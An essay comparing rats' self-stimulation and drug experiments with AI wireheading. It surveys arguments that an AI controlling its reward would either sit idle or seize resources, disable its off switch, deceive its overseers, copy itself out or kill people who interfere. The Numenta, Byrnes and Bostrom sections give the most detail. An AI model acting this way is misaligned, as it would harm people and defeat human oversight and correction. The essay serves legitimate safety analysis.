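# Differences between reward hijacking in animals and reward seizure by machines

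## What reward hijacking is and what it is said to predict about machines

In reward hijacking, an electrode or a drug activates an animal's reward circuits without a natural cause such as food or a mate. The counterpart in machines is wireheading, in which an agent gets reward by acting directly on the reward signal instead of doing what its designers meant the signal to encourage. The word comes from the wires that experimenters in the 1950s ran into the brains of rats, which worked hard for pulses of current and ignored much else. Drawing on these experiments, some writers on advanced AI expect a machine that controls its own reward to stop acting on the world, while others expect it to take whatever it needs to keep the reward coming. The experiments can help to settle this only if we know why the rats behaved as they did and whether the same causes would operate in a machine.

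### The 1954 discovery

James Olds knew very little about brain surgery when he joined Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University in 1953, and Peter Milner, a graduate student there, taught him to implant electrodes. *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) recounts that they were aiming at a part of the midbrain involved in sleep, but in one rat the electrode ended up well forward of its target. Olds switched on a brief current whenever this rat was in a particular corner, and it kept going back there. Milner then built a box with a lever that let a rat deliver the current to itself. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the results from 15 rats. Each day the lever delivered current for three hours and then did nothing for 30 minutes. The four rats with electrodes in the septal area, just above the hypothalamus,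 responded in 75 to 92% of half-minute intervals with the current on and in 6 to 21% with it off, according to SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of exam notes that reproduces the figures. At some other sites the current made little difference, and at a few the rats avoided it.

When a pulse to certain brain areas makes an animal work to receive it again, the effect is usually called brain-stimulation reward. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* quotes Olds and Milner's view that its control over the animal "is extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward". A rat ordinarily has to find food to get the reward of eating, but here it got a reward without being fed. People, not the rat, made this possible by implanting the wire and controlling the switch.

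### How a machine can act on its own reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Using this term does not imply that the agent feels anything. Training makes actions that lead to high rewards more frequent.

What counts is reward over time, so designers need a rule for weighing later reward against sooner. The usual rule is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies the value of reward for each step of delay. If the discount factor is γ, a series of rewards is worth

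r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to fetch keys and open doors in a small grid world. The discount factor γ was 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. A reward of 1 at every step, forever, has a discounted total of 100.

The number also has to reach the agent through a physical reward channel, such as a sensor, a memory register or (for a rat) an electrode. Designers hope that the only way to get a high number through the channel is to do the task. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, distinguish two ways this can fail. In the first, the measurement works as built, but the designers chose the wrong thing to measure. A robot that earns reward for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, for example,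 may drive in circles. In the second, called wireheading, the agent interferes with the measurement itself. Africa and Ting count wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, the broader term for exploiting badly specified rewards, but they point out that the remedies differ. Designers can fix the circling robot by writing a better reward, whereas preventing wireheading requires an architecture in which the agent cannot get control of the signal.

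Small trained agents already hijack their reward. Metoyer gave some grid-world agents an extra action that altered the internal state from which the program computed their reward, and most of these agents never learned the task.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) introduced the standard thought experiment, the delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent and can transform the world's output before the agent observes it. At first the box changes nothing, but the agent can reprogram it, because each of the agent's actions includes both an instruction to the box and an ordinary action on the world.

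Reward in this model runs from 0 to 1 per step, and Ring and Orseau argue that a reinforcement-learning agent will set the box to report 1 forever. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that its world contains such a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using one. Trying the box is worth at least P, since the agent receives 1 if the box is there. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes full reward in every world without a box. Trying the box is therefore the better choice once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is about 67% if r̄ is 0.5 and about 91% if r̄ is 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as confident as it needs to be, so a higher r̄ delays the switch but doesn't prevent it unless r̄ is already 1.

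Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, describes a "precise analogy" between a rat that pushes a bar to send current to its reward centre and an agent that takes an action to make a delusion box raise its observed reward. He restricts the claim to agents that have a reward signal, since an agent without one has nothing that corresponds to the rat's reward centre.

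The comparison seems right about how the reward gets in, but it is looser about what else the agent can do in the meantime. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes an apparatus in which each shock lasted half a second at most, however long the rat held the pedal down. The rat had to let go and press again for another, so stimulating itself took up all its time. Ring and Orseau's agent instructs the box and acts on the world in the same step, so faking its reward takes up none of its time. It can also overwrite the reward and leave the rest of the observation alone. Ring and Orseau contrast this with agents built to reach a goal or to predict their inputs, which have to replace what they see of the world in order to fool themselves. The machine in the thought experiment can therefore keep its reward at the maximum while still observing the world and acting on it, whereas the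 rat had only the reward, and perhaps not at its maximum.

### Two predictions

There are two usual predictions about what a capable machine would do after gaining control of its reward channel and setting the reward as high as it will go. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, gives both, saying that the outcome could be benign if the AI just stopped doing anything, but could be a problem if a powerful AI took steps to make sure that nobody interfered.

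The idle view holds that an agent in control of its own reward would stop acting on the world and so be harmless. On this view, the agent acts only to raise its reward, and once that reward reaches its maximum, nothing can raise it further. If the maximum is 1, more money or computing power would not make it 2. Conquering the world would therefore earn no more reward than sitting still, and it would take more effort.

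On the seizure view, the agent would gain resources and disable threats to keep its reward coming. Reward arrives over time, so a full score at one step does not guarantee a full score at the next, and people who find that their machine is only maintaining its own reward signal will probably want to switch it off.

Ring and Orseau give this reasoning its most exact form. They let the environment rewrite the agent's code, and they consider a simple case in which the code is either the original program or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the delusion box to report 0. The original agent, behaving optimally, receives a reward of 1 exactly when its code is intact. They then define a survival agent, which scores 1 exactly when its code is intact and has no other task. Because the two agents get the same scores in the same situations and look equally far ahead, the agent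 that has faked its reward has the same best behaviour as the survival agent.

This result covers a special case and assumes an agent that knows its environment fully. Ring and Orseau say it is reasonable to expect similar behaviour from agents that learn, but they don't prove it. An agent might also try to survive without seizing control. In discussing the goal-seeking design, they mention hiding and negotiating, as well as eliminating threats, as ways an agent might reach safety. Which of these it would pick depends on how much power it has. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) connects survival and seizure by arguing that an AI that can take control of the computer it runs on can tamper with its reward, and that skill at cyber attack would also let it copy itself across the internet, making it much harder to turn off.

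An agent that already receives the maximum reward at every step can still increase its expected total by protecting its supply. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the reward is fixed at its ceiling of 1 per step. If nothing can interrupt the supply, the expected discounted total is 100. If there is a 1% chance after each step that somebody cuts off the supply permanently, the total is about 50, so removing that risk would roughly double it. The view that such an agent would sit idle therefore needs a further assumption, perhaps that the agent gives no weight to later steps, that nothing threatens its supply, or that it cannot recognise the threat or do anything about it.

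### What "passive" can mean

The rats seem to support the idle view because they look passive. The rat at the lever is passive in two senses, since it neglects everything except the reward and fails to secure the reward's future supply, but it is not passive in the sense of staying still.

Olds writes that after the first pulse, a rat with a well-placed electrode sniffed in every corner of the box and handled whatever was in its path until it hit the pedal again. Soon it was pressing once or twice a second. Rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the next few pulses, and they tolerated more painful foot shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would accept for a meal. Olds used a maze to test whether the pressing was a kind of spasm, with each pulse setting off the next press. On the first run of the day, before any current had reached the brain, rats took over 100 seconds to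 get to the pedal on day one and about 12 seconds on day four. They were heading for a reward they had last received the day before. *Dopamine and Beyond*, a 2022 review, calls the stimulated rat a mirror image of depression.

Animals have also been observed to neglect food for the current. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) reprints Olds's account of a rat that had gone without food for 24 hours and was put on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms. The rat received the current halfway along the right arm. It learned to go to that point and always stopped there, before reaching the food. This was one animal facing one choice, and how far such neglect goes, such as whether it can starve a rat, depends heavily on the conditions.

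Olds reports that when he turned off the current after half an hour, the rat pressed the lever about seven times and went to sleep. It started again when given one free pulse. He describes no rat that did anything about an interruption beyond trying the lever. The idle view needs this observation, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The box contained little besides a lever, and the experimenter controlled the switch, so a rat had no way to protect its supply of current. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish an animal with no tendency to secure future reward from one with no means of doing so.

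Neglect does not support the idle view, because both sides expect a wireheaded machine to neglect everything except its reward. On the seizure view, this neglect is the problem, because it includes neglect of the people standing between the machine and the off switch.

The dispute depends on why the animals did not secure their supply of reward. Rats have limits that could explain it. They tire, get hungry and thirsty, and at some electrode sites appear to have had enough. Drugs lose some of their effect with repeated doses. Rats also don't know what an experimenter is or what one might do later, and very intense reward may leave them less able to think about anything. If limits like these kept the rats harmless, their harmlessness carries over only to a machine with the same limits. If the rats would have stayed at the lever even without these limits, leaving someone else in control of the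 switch, the idle view has a better case. The open questions are which of these limits explain the animals' behaviour and whether a machine would have them.

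## How both sides have argued from animals

### The Lebowski theorem

The best-known statement of the idle view is a joke that the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach tweeted in 2018 and called the Lebowski theorem. It says that a superintelligent AI won't "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function", meaning the part of the program that computes its reward. According to the blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, Bach was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had imagined an AI that tries to make paperclips and ends up turning the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. Bach's machine would foresee how much work this involved and, much like the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*, avoid it, by altering itself until it no longer cared about paperclips.

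The same post quotes a forerunner from Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971). Under Lem's "law of least resistance" for computers, a dim machine does what people tell it to, while a clever one first works out whether it would be easier to do the task or get out of it. Some machines play stupid so that people will leave them in peace. They are not quite as harmless as the idle view requires, because they already deceive their owners to protect their idleness.

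Bach compares doing the task with hacking as ways for a machine to get its reward. Even if hacking is always easier, that determines only how the machine first gets the reward. Afterwards it can guard the hack or leave it unguarded, and the effort of making paperclips doesn't affect that choice.

Rats and drug users are cited as evidence for the premise of Bach's theorem, that a creature able to reach its reward directly will do so, though animals don't appear in the theorem itself.

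Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that a capable machine would not take the shortcut. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, quotes his example of a chess machine whose goal is to win as many games as possible over its future. The machine keeps count of its wins in memory and could raise the count directly. Before doing so, though, it would use its model of the world to predict that it would spend its time raising a counter and win no more games. That future is worse by the machine's current goal, so Omohundro expects it to leave the counter alone and work hard to prevent such a change.

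This argument doesn't cover every machine. The chess machine's goal is to win games, and the counter only records them. An agent whose goal is the number itself, like the reinforcement learner in Ring and Orseau's thought experiment, loses nothing by raising it. In an essay on faked reward, Tomasik (2014) thinks the difference depends on when the agent scores a proposed change to its own code. If it uses the goals it has before the change, it will reject the change. If it uses the score its code will report afterwards, its best available action is to rewrite the code to report the maximum.

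A defender of Bach's theorem can also question how well Omohundro's machine could understand chess. If designers could make a machine understand winning so firmly that it would accept no substitute, they could presumably make it understand what people want just as firmly, and there would be little to fear from it. If they can't, the machine will probably settle for the counter. The usual reply is that many machines might stop at their counters, but one capable machine with a firm grasp of a harmful goal could be enough for a catastrophe. That seems right, though it leaves open how often a machine would settle for the counter.

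Yampolskiy doubts instead that any machine could predict the effects of changing itself reliably enough. He argues that a machine that judged such changes correctly 99% of the time, but made trillions of decisions a second, would go astray as soon as somebody turned it on. If the errors are independent, the chance of making 100 such decisions without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and for 500 decisions it is below 1%. But presumably few of a machine's decisions would concern its own reward, and some of the mistakes would be rejections of harmless changes, so the figure of trillions overstates the danger.

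People provide some evidence for Omohundro's side. Yampolskiy quotes Hibbard's remark that most people avoid drugs once they understand that the drugs would powerfully alter how they evaluate their goals. Some people take them anyway. Yampolskiy argues that this is because people have no explicit reward function and acquire their goals more or less arbitrarily, so somebody without a strong goal has no particular reason to refuse. He thinks that people devoted to a cause are less likely to take drugs, and that people who have just achieved or lost a great goal are more likely to. In support, he cites a finding that more intelligent people are more likely to experiment with drugs, but as he reports it, the finding doesn't concern their goals.

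### The Numenta exchange

*AGI and Wireheading* is a discussion on the forum of Numenta, a company that develops AI from theories about the neocortex. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do. Participants base both predictions on the same example, human drug addicts.

The thread begins with the remark that people addicted to hard drugs do things to get more drugs that they would once have found unconscionable. One participant then argues that an animal or an AGI that could modify its own brain would have no desire to give itself malign goals. It would instead addict itself to some new and easily obtained reward, remove its pains, and be "no more dangerous than an out-of-control drug addict". But the harm an addict can do is limited by one person's strength, money and skill, and a machine with much greater abilities could do a lot more damage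 while being just as far out of control.

Another participant replies with a thought experiment about a man whose only goal is to understand the brain. He could be an obsessive who searches through neuroscience books without stopping to eat, drink or sleep, and dies a couple of days later. A "cold and calculating" version of him also studies neuroscience, but learns to charm venture capitalists, recruits good staff and steals secrets from private research programmes. He eats and sleeps well because staying healthy helps him reach his goal, and he ends up understanding the brain much better than the obsessive does.

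The obsessive resembles the popular picture of the rat pressing a lever. The participant thinks that a machine with one all-consuming goal could turn out either obsessive or calculating, depending on its design and training, and that the calculating version would be much more dangerous. A calculating machine that had taken over its own reward would presumably also seize its off switch, if intense reward left its thinking intact.

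One participant in the thread takes a third position, that even a calculating machine would find easier ways to protect itself than wiping out humanity. Serious addicts often have relatives who might intervene, but they usually hide the habit rather than imprison or kill them. The machine might kill the first person who reached for the switch and threaten anyone else who tried. After perhaps dozens or hundreds of deaths, the participant suggests, people would leave it alone to enjoy its reward. This is meant as a moderate forecast, but it differs from the idle view because the machine kills people to keep its supply. The replies were that a machine would save effort only if somebody programmed it to be lazy, and that addicts still have a strong drive not to kill their friends.

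The thread also contains an argument, based on a theory of how the brain learns, that a machine might never start wireheading. In the example, an AGI gets reward in proportion to the money it earns, with the amount stored at a certain memory address. Two hypotheses fit everything it has experienced: that reward comes from earning money, and that reward comes from a high number at that address. The hypotheses imply opposite actions once the AGI can change the number itself.

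On this theory, the AGI's goals change only when its reward differs from what it predicted. It learned early on that earning money leads to reward, and this prediction has never failed. When it later works out what the memory address does, its reward still matches its prediction, so its goals don't change. They would change if it altered the number stored there once, because it would then get a large reward without having earned any money. But it has no strong motive to do this, and it may foresee that it would stop earning money afterwards. The participant concedes that it might do it anyway, by mistake or out of curiosity, or that a cosmic ray might flip one of the bits.

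If this is correct, the rat experiments can't show whether a machine would take the first step, because Olds took it for the first rat, and a rat at a lever needs only one accidental press. The participant similarly argues that timing matters, since an immature AGI with easy access to its reward channel would try it immediately and get hooked, while a mature one might decline. Somebody elsewhere in the thread suggests that foreseeing the trap should be enough to avoid it, and that a rat lacks the broad model of the world needed to foresee it.

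### Rats, natural selection and stuck machines

Some of the arguments start from a stronger claim about the rats than the early experiments support. Yampolskiy writes that rats that stimulated themselves lost all interest in food, water, sleep and sex and died early. Thomas Moynihan and Anders Sandberg, in The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021), point out that no rats died in the original experiments. They write that the story of rats starving at the lever spread as a rumour, although a 1971 study later seemed to confirm that it could happen.

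Recent writing on AI relies less on the rats. Africa and Ting, in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, mention them to explain where the word "wireheading" comes from and base no prediction on them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues for something close to the seizure view without using animals. It claims that two agents with the same final goal can differ greatly in how dangerous they are if only one of them can model its surroundings, including the people who control it. In this account, a harmless goal becomes dangerous once the agent is competent enough to recognise those people as a standing threat to it. A rat and a machine could therefore have the same goal, and the rat's harmlessness would not be evidence that the machine is harmless.

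Tomasik asks why animals don't fake their rewards more often. Part of his answer is that most animals don't know how. They can still do it by accident, for instance by coming across a drug. But he argues that an animal that prefers the drug to food and mates leaves fewer offspring, so if the drug is common enough where the species lives, natural selection will make later generations find it less rewarding. The electrode, by contrast, was new to rats, so selection could not yet have made it less appealing or given them a habit of guarding it.

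Unlike animals, machines do not inherit motives from evolution. Moynihan and Sandberg give the example of a kitchen robot, which has no inborn motive to find fuel or avoid danger, only the motives its programmers supply. Such a machine may therefore be more prone to wireheading than an animal. Because it starts without a drive to stay alive, it is also less likely to defend itself once wireheaded, at least until it works out that it must stay switched on to get more reward.

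Selection might still act on machines once they exist. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber told Tomasik in 2014 that the AIs that don't wirehead would be the ones to survive. Yampolskiy also expects competition to favour machines that don't wirehead, except where one superintelligence has no rivals. Such selection would remove machines that neglect everything except their reward, but it is less clear that it would remove a machine that had taken over its own reward and could defend itself well.

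The idle side can also point to programs that got stuck. Tomasik describes a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a bulb forever. Yampolskiy describes Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat from the late 1970s that could change its own rules and goals. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it inactive in the morning. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making new discoveries, so it could meet its goal by doing nothing. Lenat remedied this by keeping the code for the reward separate from the code Eurisko could modify.

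These cases avoid one weakness of the rat experiments, since neither a robot nor a program gets hungry or tired as a rat does. But neither machine could have done much about a threat. Tomasik expects simple reinforcement learners to get stuck because they don't model the world, and for the same reason he thinks they are too unintelligent to cause human extinction.

Moynihan and Sandberg compare the rats with a program that learned to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* in 2016. It circled endlessly, picking up items that earned reward, instead of finishing the course. This is not wireheading by Africa and Ting's definition, because the game's scoring worked as its makers had built it, and in any case the program could only steer a boat.

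*Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) applies a model of drug addiction in animals to an agent learning the video game Snake, in which a "drug" fruit is available alongside the snake's healthy food. An experiment like this can help show how a learning program might become addicted, but it isn't independent evidence that machines resemble addicts, because it starts from a model of addiction.

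### The addict who plans

Those who think a machine might seize control of its reward usually argue from human addicts instead of rats, because people can plan. Moynihan and Sandberg write that an AI with access to its own source code might become a "super-junkie", without the stupor that makes a human addict unproductive. They quote Bostrom's conjecture that such an agent might devote all its abilities to "reducing the risk of future disruption" of its reward.

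Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AGI that would learn roughly the way a brain does, has developed the comparison with addicts in the most detail. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), he imagines that programmers connect such an AGI's reward to a button on a wall. He argues that after a few presses the AGI would want more, as a person or an animal does after a few hits of an addictive drug. It would have to experience the presses first, just as people get addicted by trying a drug and not by hearing that it exists.

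Byrnes imagines giving the AGI $100,000 and promising to press the button if it turns this into $1 billion, after waiting a year to check for lawbreaking. The AGI would do the work as long as it had no easier way to get the button pressed. Once it could take the button by force or manipulate the people around it, he expects it would do so, and would probably wipe out most or all of humanity so that nobody could interfere. He is less sure what it would do next. It might force surviving people to press the button, build a robot to press it, or build more buttons.

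A few months later Byrnes made a broader argument in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), a shorter version of a dialogue he wrote that February. He uses "scheming" to mean pretending to be cooperative while looking for opportunities to escape control. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an observer could see, such as the AI's actions and the state of the world. Under such a reward, a penalty for lying is in effect a penalty for getting caught lying, so he thinks the AI would learn to avoid getting caught.

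Byrnes adds that escape would help with almost any goal. An AI in a laboratory could send a copy of itself onto the internet to gather money and power and act as a "friend on the outside". If the original wanted to wirehead, the copy could blackmail the staff into setting the original's reward to the maximum. He calls this argument simple but "not airtight", because training doesn't always find the strategy that would score highest. He also limits it to AGI that learns like a brain and to future language models that get most of their competence from reinforcement learning. He doesn't think language models did so when he wrote.

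One proposed remedy is to give the AI fake chances to escape and penalise it for taking them. Byrnes answers with another human case, in which he imagines a prisoner whom guards have several times caught trying to escape and punished harshly. Then a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, and a bus is waiting to take the prisoners abroad. Nobody would expect him to stay in his cell. Byrnes thinks the punishment taught him which attempts fail without changing his desire to escape.

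Bostrom's own discussion of rewarding an AI for obedience, in *Superintelligence* (2014), doesn't depend on addicts at all. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Bostrom proposes to pay an AI in secret number sequences that it can't counterfeit, with a cap on the total value it can ever get from them. The first token is worth 99% of the maximum, the second is worth 99% of what then remains, and so on. Their values, as shares of the maximum, are

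0.99, 0.0099, 0.000099, …

Suppose rebelling carries a 2% risk of losing the next token and obeying carries a 1% risk. If the AI can't make up the loss later, the extra risk lowers its expected reward by about 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 of the maximum. All the tokens after the first are together worth only 0.01 of the maximum. Even a rebellion certain to secure every later token would barely offset the extra risk, and if obedience would probably bring those tokens anyway, the AI does better by obeying.

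Bostrom then explains why this might fail. The operator might change his mind, fail to notice that the AI had done its part, or become incapacitated. If those risks together exceeded the risk of trying to take over the reward mechanism, the AI would do better to try. On his account, then, whether a reward-seeking machine seizes control depends on how it values later rewards and how much it can trust the people supplying them, not on craving.

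### The argument from disanalogy

The idle view's critics usually answer the rat experiments by pointing to a difference between rats and machines. Their argument has a general form:

1. Animals that can trigger their own reward do X.
2. A limit L explains why they do X.
3. Machines lack L.
4. So X is weak evidence about what machines would do.

For the rats, X is their failure to secure the supply of current, and L might be that they didn't know an experimenter could cut it off.

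The argument depends mostly on step 2. Rats differ from machines in many ways, but most of the differences, such as having fur, are irrelevant. To show that a limit explains the animals' behaviour, one needs some reason to think they would have behaved differently without it. The best evidence comes from experiments that change only the limit.

Such experiments can mislead when any one of several limits would be enough to produce the behaviour. A rat can't reach the experimenter's switch, so feeding and resting it would not make it protect its supply. Hunger and fatigue might still stop a rat that could reach the switch. Step 3 also needs checking for each machine, since a program that only plays *CoastRunners* has no more idea of an experimenter than a rat does.

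How weak the evidence becomes depends on how well the limit accounts for the behaviour. Let H be the hypothesis that control over its own reward makes any agent passive, and let R be the rival hypothesis that the limit made the rats passive. Observing X changes the odds between them according to Bayes' rule:

P(H | X) / P(R | X) = [P(X | H) / P(X | R)] × [P(H) / P(R)]

If both hypotheses predict with certainty that the rats would be passive, the bracketed ratio, which compares how well they predict X, is 1, and the rats' behaviour favours neither. Suppose instead that H makes passivity certain while R gives it a probability of 80%. The ratio is then 1.25, which would move someone who began at even odds to about 56% for H. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a limit can remove most of the rats' evidential value without fully explaining their behaviour.

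### The same test applied to addicts

Critics of the idle view seldom apply this test to their own favourite example, the drug addict. Addicts lie, steal and plan to get their next dose, but they may do so for reasons that need not apply to a machine. Withdrawal makes going without the drug painful, and tolerance weakens the effect of the same dose. Drugs also cost money, and other people often try to keep addicts away from them. A machine that has set its own reward to the maximum doesn't have to buy the next dose, and it suffers nothing like withdrawal unless its design includes it. Byrnes himself wonders whether designers could build an AGI that is drawn to the reward button but feels little anxiety without it.

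The scheming addict is therefore weak evidence for the seizure view, for the same reason that the passive rat is weak evidence for the idle view. But withdrawal and tolerance push addicts to act, while fatigue and ignorance would hold a rat back. The addict who hides the habit and harms nobody is also weak evidence for the idle view, because that restraint may depend on human motives that nobody has put into the machine.

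Some of the seizure side's examples are stronger. Byrnes points out that he needs to taste a delicious restaurant meal only once to become very good at getting back to the restaurant, even if that means booking a table and working out which bus to take during roadworks. He can do this because he remembers the reward and can plan, not because of withdrawal or tolerance, and a capable machine could presumably remember and plan too. The example supports the claim that an agent with foresight will arrange to get more of what rewarded it, but not the claim that it will use force, since Byrnes gets his meal by booking a table.

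The prisoner is a less convincing case. He wants to get out partly because prison is unpleasant, so he resembles a machine that people are keeping from its reward. A machine that already gives itself the maximum reward has something to lose if people interfere, but nothing about its present situation drives it to leave.

If the test rules out the rats as evidence, confidence in the idle view should return to what it would have been without Olds's experiments. It need not fall to zero, because there may be other grounds for the view, such as the behaviour of Eurisko or an argument about effort. The same holds for the seizure view if the test rules out the addicts. Ring and Orseau's comparison between a self-rewarding agent and a survival agent involves no animals, so the test does not weaken it.

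Evidence against one view is not always evidence for the other. Evidence that makes the idle view less likely could instead favor Omohundro's machine, which never fakes its reward, or Byrnes's AGI in the period when it works for presses of the button. It could also favor a machine that hides what it has done and otherwise leaves people alone. The Numenta participant who contrasted the obsessive with the calculating man was similarly cautious, writing that a wireheading AGI "might or might not be dangerous".

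## Satiation and fatigue

A rat that stimulates its own brain eventually stops. It may be satiated, meaning that receiving the reward has reduced its desire for it, or it may want the reward as much as ever but be too tired to keep pressing the lever. The difference matters for machines because a program has no muscles to tire, but its designers could perhaps give it a reward that it can get enough of.

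### Olds's 48-hour experiments

Olds looked for satiation by varying how long his rats could press the lever. Rats that had it for an hour a day usually pressed at the same rate throughout the hour, for as many days or months as he tested them. One with an electrode at the back of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, pressed about 5,000 times an hour on each of 15 days. Another, with an electrode just below the septal area, pressed about 750 times an hour, and an hour was evidently too short to satiate a rat at either site.

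Olds then left the lever on for a day or two at a stretch. One rat, with its electrode towards the front of the hypothalamus, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed pressing at the same rate. Olds calls this typical of rats with hypothalamic electrodes, which kept pressing "as long as physiological endurance permitted".

All the rats with forebrain electrodes, by contrast, slowed down early and sharply in long sessions, and Olds thought they were showing "some genuine satiation". One rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times in an hour when it had the lever for only an hour a day. When it had the lever for 24 hours, it pressed 1,000 times in the whole day, or about 42 times an hour on average.

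The hypothalamic rat's sleep suggests that it stopped because of fatigue rather than satiation. Satiation should build up with the amount of reward received, so a rat nearing satiation would gradually slow down. This rat kept up its rate through tens of thousands of pulses. After sleeping, it resumed pressing at its full rate, although sleep had restored only its strength and had not undone the reward it had already received. The simplest explanation is that the rat had wanted the current all along but had become too tired to continue.

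The rat's return to pressing after sleep doesn't by itself prove that it stopped from fatigue rather than satiation, because satiation can also wear off during sleep. Its steady rate of pressing during the 26 hours before it slept is better evidence.

Muscle fatigue is also a poor explanation of why the septal rat slowed down after 1,000 presses, since a hypothalamic rat could make nearly 50 times as many in a day. But the brain tissue around the septal rat's electrode may have become less responsive to the current, which would look much like satiation to an observer.

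Valenstein and Beer (1964) ran a much longer test in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, leaving one rat with the lever for 20 days. The rat averaged 29.2 responses a minute over the entire period, including any time it spent asleep, for a total of about 840,000. The experimenters ended the test, and their day-by-day analysis gave no indication that the rat would have stopped. Fatigue can interrupt this kind of behaviour, but it didn't end it in this animal.

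### A full stomach and a live electrode

Eating normally makes food less appealing because it fills the stomach and changes the blood, but electrical stimulation of the brain does neither. Panksepp (1967), in *A study of relations between intracranial self-stimulation and operant behavior*, pointed out that the lack of satiation at hypothalamic sites could therefore have two explanations. Each pulse might make the rat want the next one more, or the brain might simply receive no signal that the rat has had enough.

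Panksepp tried to supply such a signal. Four rats pressed a lever for current to the lateral hypothalamus, and with every fifth press a pump put about 0.065 ml of water, milk or sugar solution into the rat's stomach. Two rats began to stop for minutes at a time, one after 22 ml of milk and the other after 9 ml. Between these pauses they pressed as fast as before. A few free pulses brought them back to the lever, but each time they stopped sooner.

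The other two rats kept pressing as before. One was still pressing after 59 ml of sugar solution had raised its weight by 21%. Panksepp ended the session to try to save the rat, but found it dead the next morning.

The results from these four rats suggest that an electrode can deliver reward at a point in the brain that ordinary signals of fullness don't reach. If so, the rats failed to satiate partly because of where the experimenter put the electrode. Four rats are too few to show how common each pattern is.

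A machine could also avoid satiation by seizing its reward. Suppose designers make a cleaning robot's reward shrink as the room gets cleaner, so that the robot has little incentive to keep cleaning a clean room. If the robot learns to write directly to the memory register that holds the final reward value, it bypasses the calculation that shrinks the reward. A limit on the reward for the task therefore doesn't automatically limit the hijacked reward.

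Rats sometimes limit the strength of the current, even while they keep taking it for hours. *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1*, a web page about an early experiment, describes a box with two levers. Both delivered the same brief train of pulses, but one raised the current slightly for the next train and the other lowered it. Five-minute periods with stimulation alternated with five-minute periods without it. One rat kept the current within fairly narrow bounds for 360 minutes by occasionally switching levers, and another did so for 240 minutes.

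These two rats evidently preferred a moderate current to the strongest available, but they weren't sated, since they didn't lose interest in the moderate current. They may have preferred it because a stronger current spreads further through the brain. Olds found that raising the current in the middle of the hypothalamus could temporarily reduce pressing, which he attributed to the current reaching neighbouring areas where stimulation is unpleasant.

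### How rats space their doses of cocaine

Drugs give a clearer case of animals that stop because of what they have already received. In a typical experiment, a rat presses a lever to inject a fixed dose of cocaine through a tube in its vein. After a few quick injections, it settles into a regular rhythm, with longer gaps between larger doses. *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* reports average gaps of 4.3 minutes at 0.25 mg, 10.7 minutes at 0.75 mg and 17.4 minutes at 1.5 mg, so the rats waited about four times as long after a dose six times as large.

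Vladimir Tsibulsky and Andrew Norman, pharmacologists at the University of Cincinnati, explain the rhythm with a "satiety threshold", a level of cocaine in the body above which a rat is unlikely to inject itself again. In *Satiety threshold* (1999), they put this level at about 1.7 mg per kg of body weight and estimated that the amount of cocaine in a rat halves every 8.2 minutes.

The spacing follows from these two numbers. Let S be the threshold, D the dose and h the time in which the level halves. Just after an injection the rat has S + D in its body, and it injects itself again when the level has fallen back to S. The gap T is therefore

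T = h × log₂(1 + D/S)

Tsibulsky and Norman (2000) built an equivalent formula into the software they describe in *A program for the design and analysis of drug self-administration studies*. If the dose equals the threshold, the rat starts from 2S and waits one halving time, or 8.2 minutes. If the dose is three times the threshold, it starts from 4S and waits twice as long.

The 1999 study also tested directly whether the level of cocaine stops a rat from pressing. If it does, a rat should not press while its level is kept just above the threshold. The experimenters infused cocaine continuously at about 2 micrograms per kg per second, roughly the rate at which a rat at the threshold clears the drug. The rats gave themselves no cocaine during the infusion. This is much better evidence than the spacing alone, because the experimenters controlled the supposed cause and got the predicted effect.

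In *The progressive ratio and fixed ratio 1 schedules of cocaine self-administration*, Tsibulsky and Norman (2022) later tested a wider range of doses on six rats. In one session that they present as typical, the gaps between doses averaged 71 seconds when each dose was 0.3 micromoles per kg and 1,113 seconds, or about 18½ minutes, when each was 40 times as large. They calculated that the rat had 2.9 micromoles per kg in its body when it took a small dose and 3.4 when it took a large one.

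These levels were calculated from the doses and times, not measured in the blood, so the agreement could partly result from the method. But the formula still predicts the gaps well with a single threshold for both doses. With a threshold of 3.2 and a halving time of 500 seconds, it gives gaps of 65 and 1,124 seconds.

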